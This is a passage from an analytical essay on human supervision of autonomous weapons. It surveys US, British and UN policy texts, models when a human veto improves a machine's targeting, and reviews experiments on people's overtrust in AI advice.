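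The weakness of this definition is that a certificate shows what people have learned, but not whether they used it. At the garage, a fully certified staff could have followed the whole procedure with a file that was nine days old. Their approval would have met Deveraux's definition, although nobody would have looked at the truck. Deveraux partly addresses this by suggesting that the Pentagon could bar autonomous weapons from attacking people or wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. That would have saved the drilling truck but also ruled out attacking the launchers. He worries that strict target limits would make the weapons much less useful, and prefers to leave most restrictions to commanders.

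British policy is similarly flexible. In 2022 the defense ministry opposed weapons that would identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person watching in real time could provide this involvement, but so could people who set the weapon's limits beforehand. The policy therefore accepts some attacks that nobody watches, if people have considered them properly in advance. It does not require those people to have combat experience.

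### The UN text and the Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for twelve years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, a human must assess whether the weapon's use meets legal obligations, and those responsible should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

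The draft covers training in two places. Under it, states should train operators and the chain of command to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits in the circumstances where they expect to use it, and train personnel to understand the instructions for its use. States should also provide understandable displays and try to reduce automation bias. The training is almost entirely about the system and the rules. Like the American directive, the draft does not include combat training.

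The term "context-appropriate" left open when the human has to exercise control. In 2025 the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether control beforehand can be enough (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The answer affects whether armies should concentrate on training operators or planners.

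The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that three days earlier the draft still allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets and mission. Human Rights Watch also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". That seems to have failed, since Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" shortly before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, Turkey accepted the phrase on the understanding that it set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

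At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The chair told delegates that the text still required control and human judgment, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. His summary did not mention training. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

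The final text defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do without an operator's intervention. The chair distinguished an attack on one particular formation that personnel have picked out from an attack on a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. "Any launcher within these two square kilometers" is a class, so the munition at the garage falls under the definition, but a swarm sent against one known group of tanks may not. The chair also spoke of personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", which includes the operator more clearly than Article 57 does.

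The definition may cover more than governments intended. It applies to a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this could include sensors and analytical software that only feed data to a network. If so, states might have to review such software as part of a weapon, and the requirement of human judgment could extend to the analysts who use it. Their work seems to fall outside the American directive.

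In November the CCW's review conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Governments will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favored a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The extension creates no new duty for operators, and unless governments negotiate elsewhere, existing law and national policies will remain the main rules until at least the end of 2028.

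The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and wants binding rules. It relies more on restricting the weapon's task than on the operator's skill. In August, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to keep the detailed measures on human judgment and control and to add two restrictions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a serious risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A tank stays a military object, but a civilian bus carrying troops may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon arrives.

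The second restriction would have ruled out a plan to hit the garage itself, because the garage was a military objective only while the brigade used it. The munition, however, was targeting launchers, which are military by nature, and it misidentified a drilling truck as one. Someone would still have had to foresee or notice that error.

### Five seconds to decide

The diplomats did not specify how much control a human must have, but ARI asked Congress to pass a law giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. Defenses that must act without delay would be exempt.

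The purpose is to make human approval the default, so that the military has to justify removing the person. The group thinks this is urgent because modern software learns its rules from examples and can fail without warning. For instance, the Pentagon's Maven program had learned mainly from images of the Middle East, and was little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its developers added pictures from there. An inspector could also check a fixed minimum against the weapon's log, which is a practical advantage over requiring "appropriate" judgment.

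According to ARI, people can hardly form a picture of a situation in under three seconds, and they gain little after about seven. These figures are less certain than they look, because one of ARI's sources is a 2017 laboratory study of driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, and asked them to reconstruct where the cars had been. Accuracy stopped improving at about 7 to 12 seconds, but judgments of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20. The participants did not have to decide whether a vehicle was a legitimate target or whether the people around it were civilians.

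The paper's five-second minimum also conflicts with its own argument. It argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator can't take in a recommendation and override it, so the difference between automatic and manual operation loses its meaning. ARI calls the figure a bare minimum and accepts that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine, but an army could treat the minimum as sufficient. The operator at the garage had about twenty seconds, four times the proposed window, and could still have missed the drilling truck.

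The exceptions are also a problem. Missile defense, where time is shortest, would be exempt. When an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can't use the five seconds, and ARI concedes that autonomy is most valuable in these conditions. Commanders would therefore have to keep the weapon out of jammed areas or ask for waivers, which might become routine in a long war.

The group's second proposal might help the operator more. Before buying an AI system, the Pentagon would have to obtain a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. If the document for the garage munition had listed folded masts as a known cause of error, the operator would have known what to look for in those twenty seconds.

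## When a human check improves a machine's decisions

Having a person check an autonomous weapon's attacks helps only if the person stops enough bad attacks to make up for the good ones they stop by mistake. This gets harder as the machine gets better, and the person may also lose the skill to do it. Laws and policies on autonomous weapons, however, mostly assume that an attack is safer when a person checks it.

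### What automation leaves to people

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest work, usually when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that this work calls for someone more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has removed the routine work through which people become skilled.

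Experienced plant operators could move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do this may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they understand little of what they are taught in a classroom unless they also practice it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack them.

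An operator also has to know the current situation. People who ran industrial plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process. The operator who suddenly receives an image of the garage at three in the morning has had no time to prepare in this way.

Simply watching the machine is not much easier. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is also unclear how a person could tell which of those decisions to reject, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

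That seems too strong for targeting, because a supervisor may know something the machine does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts well whether a man will go to the movies, until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg can correct the formula without being better at prediction in general. A water engineer could recognize the drilling truck even if the software were better at reading satellite images. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that child-welfare workers were more likely to override a risk score when the computer had badly miscalculated it, apparently because they had other information about the family.

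Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or else practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. She found it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence". Operators might need the most training for the most successful systems, in which they rarely have to intervene. For faults that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. By that reasoning, giving an operator a few seconds to veto an attack cannot make up for a weapon that fails dangerously.

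Her paper argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure how fast skill fades, but military researchers have taken it seriously. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) of the US Army Research Laboratory grouped the problems of people who supervise automated air defenses under skill decay and the loss of situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next).

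### Whether moral skill fades too

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Vallor (2013) applied a similar argument to soldiers' moral judgment. Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire virtues by practice, much as they acquire skills. Soldiers learn restraint by deciding when to use force and having others correct them. If machines make those decisions, soldiers lose the practice, and Vallor calls the result moral deskilling.

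Vallor holds that nobody is qualified to override a decision without expertise in making decisions of the same or a similar kind, and that supervising machines would not provide this expertise. A person who has a fraction of a second for each veto, or who must watch hundreds of drones, might have less discretion than an air traffic controller. Vallor doubts that books could replace the missing practice, or that simulators would have enough "moral gravity". She would regret the loss even if the machines harmed no more civilians than soldiers do, because she thinks military virtue is what separates soldiers from criminals and mercenaries.

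One objection is that soldiers already make decisions with little time for moral reflection. Vallor replies that a virtuous person can quickly see the right course without working it out from principles, so haste makes earlier practice more important.

If she is right, a supervisor needs practice in decisions about force, but not necessarily in combat. A targeting officer who has reviewed five hundred files has often had to weigh damage to an apartment building against the value of destroying a rocket launcher, while an infantryman who has mostly returned fire may never have done so. An auditor can also find fraud in a bank she couldn't run, so checking a decision probably doesn't always require experience in making it.

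Vallor offers no measurements and accepts that whether a technology erodes skill depends on how people use it. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, predicts a similar decline in military ethics, also based on argument rather than data. Vallor would automate only decisions that people consistently get badly wrong. For other decisions, artificial intelligence could point out morally important features of the battlefield and leave the choice to soldiers.

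### Evidence from colonoscopies

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the large intestine. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the clinics introduced the AI with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

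A drop of six percentage points is large, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex, but other differences between the patients could still explain part of it. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

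A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after it was removed.

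Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. When the clinics recorded the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Norwegian trial had weaknesses, since doctors judged the size of each growth by eye and some inexperienced doctors did fewer than twenty-five examinations in the last phase.

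Neither study shows how well doctors notice an AI's mistakes, which a weapon's supervisor has to do. The doctors in both studies also kept examining patients themselves. A supervisor who only approves or rejects a machine's proposals gets less practice, so their skill might fade more or never form.

### A model of the check

A simple model shows how much skill a check requires. Suppose a machine proposes targets and a share e of them are wrong. A supervisor reviews each proposal and can only approve or veto it. The catch rate c is the share of wrong targets that the supervisor stops, and the false-veto rate f is the share of right targets that the supervisor wrongly stops. Out of every N proposals, the supervisor corrects N × e × c decisions and spoils N × (1 − e) × f. The check raises total accuracy only if it corrects more than it spoils, which means

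c/f > (1 − e)/e

In this example, 10 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong. The rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Machine alone | With a novice | With an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | – | 20% | 70% |
| False-veto rate | – | 10% | 3% |
| Wrong targets attacked | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Right targets vetoed | 0 | 90 | 27 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 830 | 943 |

Right targets outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a human check reduces errors only if the operator is more than nine times as likely to veto a wrong target as a right one (c/f > 9). The expert is about 23 times as likely, but the novice is only twice as likely, so the novice's vetoes cause more errors than they prevent.

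In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people reviewed the output of a lie-detection model that was right 90 percent of the time, and their final answers were right 76 percent of the time. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together helped where the AI was not already better than the people.

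Total accuracy treats an attack on a water company's truck and the escape of a rocket launcher as equally bad, which few people would accept. Suppose instead that one wrongful strike is as bad as k missed targets. The condition becomes

c/f > (1 − e)/(ke)

At k = 5 the threshold falls from 9 to 1.8, and the novice's check is slightly better than no check. It prevents 20 wrongful strikes, which count as much as 100 missed targets, and causes 90 missed targets. Two people could agree on how well a novice performs and still disagree about whether the novice should supervise, because they choose different values of k. The right value also depends on the target. Missing a missile heading for a crowded port might be worse than most mistaken attacks.

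A high k makes the novice look more useful, but it also weakens the case for using the weapon at all. With the novice's help, the machine attacks 810 right targets and 80 wrong ones. If a wrongful strike is worse than missing about ten targets, attacking none of them would be better. With the expert's help, that threshold rises to about 29.

The more accurate the machine, the more skilled a supervisor must be to improve its decisions. If only 1 percent of the targets are wrong, c/f has to exceed 99 at k = 1, and even the expert lowers the number of correct decisions from 990 to 967. At k = 5 the expert's check still helps, but the novice's does not. The expert might also find it harder to maintain a catch rate of 70 percent, since the remaining errors may be the hardest to see. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that untrained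 people caught fewer of a face-recognition program's false matches at its stricter settings. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe a "dominance trap" in medical cases, in which a machine's large advantage discourages people from correcting it. This is no reason to prefer a worse machine, because a 1 percent error rate means 10 wrongful strikes instead of 100 before anybody checks.

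An army might try to improve the novice's check by telling the novice to be more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out errors or signals, shows why this may backfire. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, it separates a person's ability to tell right from wrong items from their general readiness to object. The measure of ability is

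d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f)

where Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The novice's d′ is about 0.44 and the expert's about 2.4. If the novice becomes suspicious enough to catch half the wrong targets, with no gain in ability, the false-veto rate rises to about 33 percent. The novice then stops 50 wrong targets and 297 right ones. At k = 5 the check no longer pays.

A test that scores people only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion. To find out whether someone can supervise a weapon, an examiner also has to include real launchers that look a little odd and see whether the person lets the attack on them proceed.

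### How much time and how many machines

If 1,000 targets come up in 24 hours, roughly the pace US forces reached in the 2026 war on Iran, a single reviewer working without a break has 86 seconds for each. That is enough time to notice that the file on the garage is nine days old, but probably not to get a new picture or call the water company. An army with enough competent people can add reviewers. Reviewing every target for half an hour would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight hours each.

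It could also have reviewers focus on doubtful cases. Suppose the software flags the 200 proposals with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 60 of the 100 wrong ones. An expert who reviews only these has more than seven minutes for each. At the same catch and false-veto rates, the expert raises the number of correct decisions to 938, almost as many as by reviewing all 1,000. But this works only if wrong proposals tend to get low confidence scores. If the software gives a high score to "launcher" whenever it detects a folded mast, the expert will never see the drilling truck.

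How many machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can work alone and how much attention it then needs. If a drone flies by itself for ten minutes and then needs thirty seconds of an operator's time, one operator could in theory handle 21 drones, since the full cycle of 630 seconds divided by 30 is 21. This works only if the drones need attention one at a time. If they need it at random times, there is about a three-in-five chance that another drone will need attention before the operator has finished with the first. An operator with only twenty seconds to stop an attack may still be busy with another drone.

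In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe a simulation in which people supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles at once. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared quickly or slowly. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues caution that these results are narrow, and that the limit depends on the task, the level of automation, and the operator's training and experience. The participants gave the missiles only high-level instructions, so they might have managed far fewer if they had to judge each target's intelligence file. Too little work can also be a problem, because people with almost nothing to do stop paying attention.

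### What the model leaves out

In the model, c is a fixed property of the supervisor, but it also depends on which mistakes the machine makes. If the expert looks at the same blurred image as the software, both may misread the same folded mast. If this cuts the expert's catch rate to 20 percent while the false-veto rate stays at 3 percent, correct decisions fall to 893, fewer than the machine makes alone.

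People can also mistake repeated evidence for new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who underestimates how much of an AI's information they already have. When the overlap is large, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. One remedy is for the reviewer to judge the target before seeing the machine's label. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent judgments gave better results than showing people the AI's advice first. Better still, the reviewer could use a different source, such as the water company, though this takes time.

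Fatigue also changes the result. If the expert tires after six hours, or 250 targets, and then performs like the novice, the total for the day is 858 correct decisions. A one-hour test would not reveal this effect.

The model understates the value of a human check in one respect, because it holds the machine's error rate fixed. A supervisor who reports that the software confuses drilling trucks with launchers may save only one truck that night, but engineers can use the report to prevent the same mistake later. But the supervisor can't do anything about launchers the machine never proposes as targets.

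The model also doesn't cover who is responsible. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A novice who approves targets all day at 86 seconds each would be on record as having approved 80 wrongful strikes, most of which they had little chance of recognizing.

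## Experiments on people without military training

Psychologists can use simulations to test whether an ordinary person would stop a mistaken attack. They can give students a simulated drone and a machine that advises them, then observe what the students do when the advice is wrong.

### Advice from a robot that was guessing

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments using simulated missions, the first with 135 university students and the second with 423 American adults recruited online. On each of twelve missions, participants saw eight gray aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a check for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant said which mark it had carried and how sure they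 were. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and finally the participant decided whether to fire a missile.

So that participants would take the experiment seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so holding fire was not a safe choice.

The robot contradicted participants on half the missions, whether or not their answers were correct. They didn't know it was guessing. It had told them that it could process such images, that it might be wrong, and that the final decision was theirs. They still changed most of the answers it contradicted.

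| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decision contrary to first identification after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

These averages imply that the students gave up about 53 percent of their correct first answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones when the robot contradicted them, assuming their first answers were as accurate on those missions as on the others. The same calculation for the online adults gives 70 percent of correct answers, but that figure is less reliable because it would mean they gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite.

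The fall in accuracy applies only to missions on which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer. Over all twelve missions, accuracy therefore fell to roughly 63 percent for the students and 53 percent for the online adults, whose score was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

These people were mistaken to assume, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task, but it isn't obvious that they were foolish. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers on average, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and anyone who believes the robot is better should usually defer to it. Their only clue to the robot's actual ability was how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was right nine times in ten would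 have contradicted a typical student on about four of the twelve missions instead of six, and few people would notice the difference.

Participants also became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement meant nothing. A supervisor's reported confidence in a target may therefore reflect only the software's agreement.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot projected on a wall. Online, people changed 67.9 percent of the answers that a talking humanoid contradicted and 65.1 percent of those that a plain machine contradicted in text. Military operators would probably defer almost as much to software that displayed its advice as plain text.

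Real targeting software does better than guessing, so deference to it would do less damage. If the students behaved the same way toward a weapon that was right about nine targets in ten, they would stop about 34 percent of the wrong targets and 8 percent of the right ones. If they relied on their own first answers instead, they would stop 72 percent of the wrong targets but also 28 percent of the right ones. By the break-even rule, both checks lower total accuracy, and both are worth having if a wrongful strike is as bad as five missed targets. Deference would prevent many needless vetoes, but it would also remove more than half the protection that civilians would otherwise get. The real loss of protection might be a little smaller, because participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

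The experiment tested memory for a symbol, which is unlike recognizing a truck. The symbol was gone by the time the robot disagreed, so participants could not check it again, whereas an operator at the garage still has the image on the screen. This may make a large difference. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a shooting simulation in which officer cadets could see the target for themselves. Machine labels had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong.

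Holbrook and colleagues also did not test advice from a person. People who are uncertain often defer to other people, so the results do not show that advice from a machine influences them more than the same advice from a person would.

### What knowledge of AI changes

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared a machine adviser with a human one. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants saw pictures of military aircraft and used the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. An adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as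 either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, but the adviser agreed with them in about half of those rounds. If hardly anyone switched after agreement, people switched in a little under half of the disagreements. The 23 percent looks much lower than Holbrook and colleagues' figures partly because it includes the rounds in which the adviser agreed.

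Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how switching varied with a person's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched to follow the algorithm about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, complete beginners distrust the algorithm, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge know when to question it.

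If this is right, a short introductory course in AI could make a supervisor worse. But the evidence is weaker than one would expect from a sample of 9,000. Only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so there is little data on the top of the knowledge scale. The measure of switching also included switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so a low rate may reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. Among people who had done badly in practice, however, those with more background in AI used the algorithm's advice more accurately, which favors good judgment.

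Most participants were also very bad at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, while guessing would have given them 2.5. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice, so it is hard to describe taking it as a bias.

Skill at the task may matter more than knowledge of AI. People who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25 percent of the algorithm's recommendations, and how well tested the algorithm was made little difference to them. People with perfect practice scores switched 20 percent of the time for the tested algorithm and 16 percent for the untested one. They seem to have been better at using what they knew about the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since participants saw their results. Some of the perfect scores must also have been luck, so the survey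 can't separate the effect of skill from that of confidence.

People also deferred to the human analyst. They switched their answers most often for the analyst when the adviser was fully tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

The index measured general AI background, such as programming experience or having read about AI in the news, not knowledge of a specific system. An operator who had spent a week with a munition might know its weaknesses and still fail the quiz. The survey dates from 2022, and far more people have used AI since, so the group with "some background" may now behave differently.

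### Who has to be the better judge

A good adviser can improve people's decisions even if they follow its advice too often, so measuring deference does not show whether the human is useful. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that *Humanwashing* cites, covers 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), a fairly large gain. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

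The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse, with an effect size of -0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cabrera and others that used the same setup for several tasks and measured the percentage of correct answers.

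| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an operator in the loop. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the finding that people with perfect practice scores paid more attention to whether the algorithm had been tested.

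An average over a whole task can hide the cases in which a supervisor has information that the software lacks. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also slightly overstates that performer's ability, because some of the winners were lucky. The negative averages therefore do not prove that a weapon would be safer without a supervisor, but they make it unlikely that an operator who has less information than the machine about every aspect of the target will improve its decisions.

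Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Even with better AI, people apparently still don't know when to overrule it. The automated review may contain errors that small manual checks did not catch, but its results agree closely with those of the earlier review, which people did by hand.

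The newer review also suggests that dividing the work may help, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In targeting, the software might match shapes while a person checks the age of the file and asks who uses the garage now, instead of both looking at the same photograph. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had divided the work in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence.

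### Explanations, warnings and delay

The 2024 review found that neither explanations of the AI's advice nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the studies that used them may have differed in other ways too. Many engineers hope that a machine that explains its advice will be easier to correct, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would make explanations a condition of proper human control.

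In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model changed how much participants relied on an AI's predictions, but not how often the participants were right. Participants were best at telling good predictions from bad ones when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that a lack of feedback may explain the mixed results. Of the 74 papers behind the 2024 review, only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each decision. When people got both explanations and this feedback, the human–AI combination outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback it fell short by 0.31. The idea is plausible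 because an explanation is hard to evaluate if people never find out whether it was true. However, the 0.30 estimate is based on 24 results and the true effect could easily be zero, and none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally.

If Berger and colleagues are right, armies have a problem, because operators in a war may never learn whether their judgments were correct. Practice on old cases with known answers could provide that feedback, and civilians could do this practice as easily as soldiers.

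Warnings seem to help less than one would hope. In the third experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images of light and dark cells with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of image. People without the AI misclassified 4 percent of these images, compared with 35 percent for people who used the AI without a warning and 32 percent for those warned that it could make mistakes. The warning made more difference in a second phase, when the error rates for the same kind of image were 24 percent without a warning and 15 percent with one. It seems to have done more to keep people from learning the AI's error than from accepting it in the first place.

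Giving people longer to think may not be enough either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended, if anything, to follow wrong advice more often. They chose to take longer, perhaps because they were unsure, so the result is weak evidence about a delay that the software imposes. It is still a reason to doubt that the guaranteed five seconds ARI proposes would help much unless the operator has something useful to do in that time.

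Holbrook and colleagues recommend making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. Yet their own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most of those it contradicted still changed their minds. Judging first doesn't give people a reason to stand firm, but it does keep a record of what they thought, which an army could use to send disagreements to a second reviewer.

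### No soldiers to compare them with

These experiments show fairly clearly that people without military training often defer to a machine when they are unsure, even when it is wrong. They don't show that soldiers would do better. Holbrook and colleagues say that future work should include people with relevant expertise, such as soldiers and police. Studies of how people rely on AI often lack such participants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counted 22 of these studies, and 20 used lay people or online workers.

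Besides lacking combat training, the participants were new to the machine and often new to the task. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical experiment in the 2024 review had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions. The participants' mistakes could therefore come from not knowing the system or from not knowing how to judge targets. A civilian analyst with two years of experience and a month on the software has also never been a soldier, but is not new to the task or the machine.

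Some experiments have tested military personnel. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), West Point cadets given the aircraft task followed wrong advice less often than civilians of similar age and education. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reports an experiment in which Israeli military personnel tended to reject an algorithm's targeting advice.

Adding soldiers to an existing experiment would not always show whether combat experience helps. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' simulation had to remember whether a photograph had carried a check or a tilde, and a veteran would have no advantage at that. He might be more stubborn when the robot contradicted him, but his combat experience would not help him judge whether he was right. To test whether experience helps, the pictures would have to show something a veteran might interpret better than a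 civilian, such as men standing around a truck with cups of tea.

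## Experiments comparing novices with soldiers, pilots and officers

An officer may judge targets better than a student for several reasons. Armies select their officers, so she may have been better at it before she joined. She may have learned the skill in training or in combat, or she may take more care because her rank makes her answerable for others. These explanations suggest different policies. If selection explains the gap, an army should test candidates for the job, and if training does, it can teach civilians. If only combat produces the skill, the army depends on people who have fought and will run out of them during a long peace.

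Few experiments separate the effects of selection, training and combat experience. West Point cadets followed wrong advice from a machine less often than civilians of similar age and education. The cadets had passed a demanding selection process and had some military training, but most cadets have never fought, so combat experience probably does not explain the difference.

### Controlling the drone

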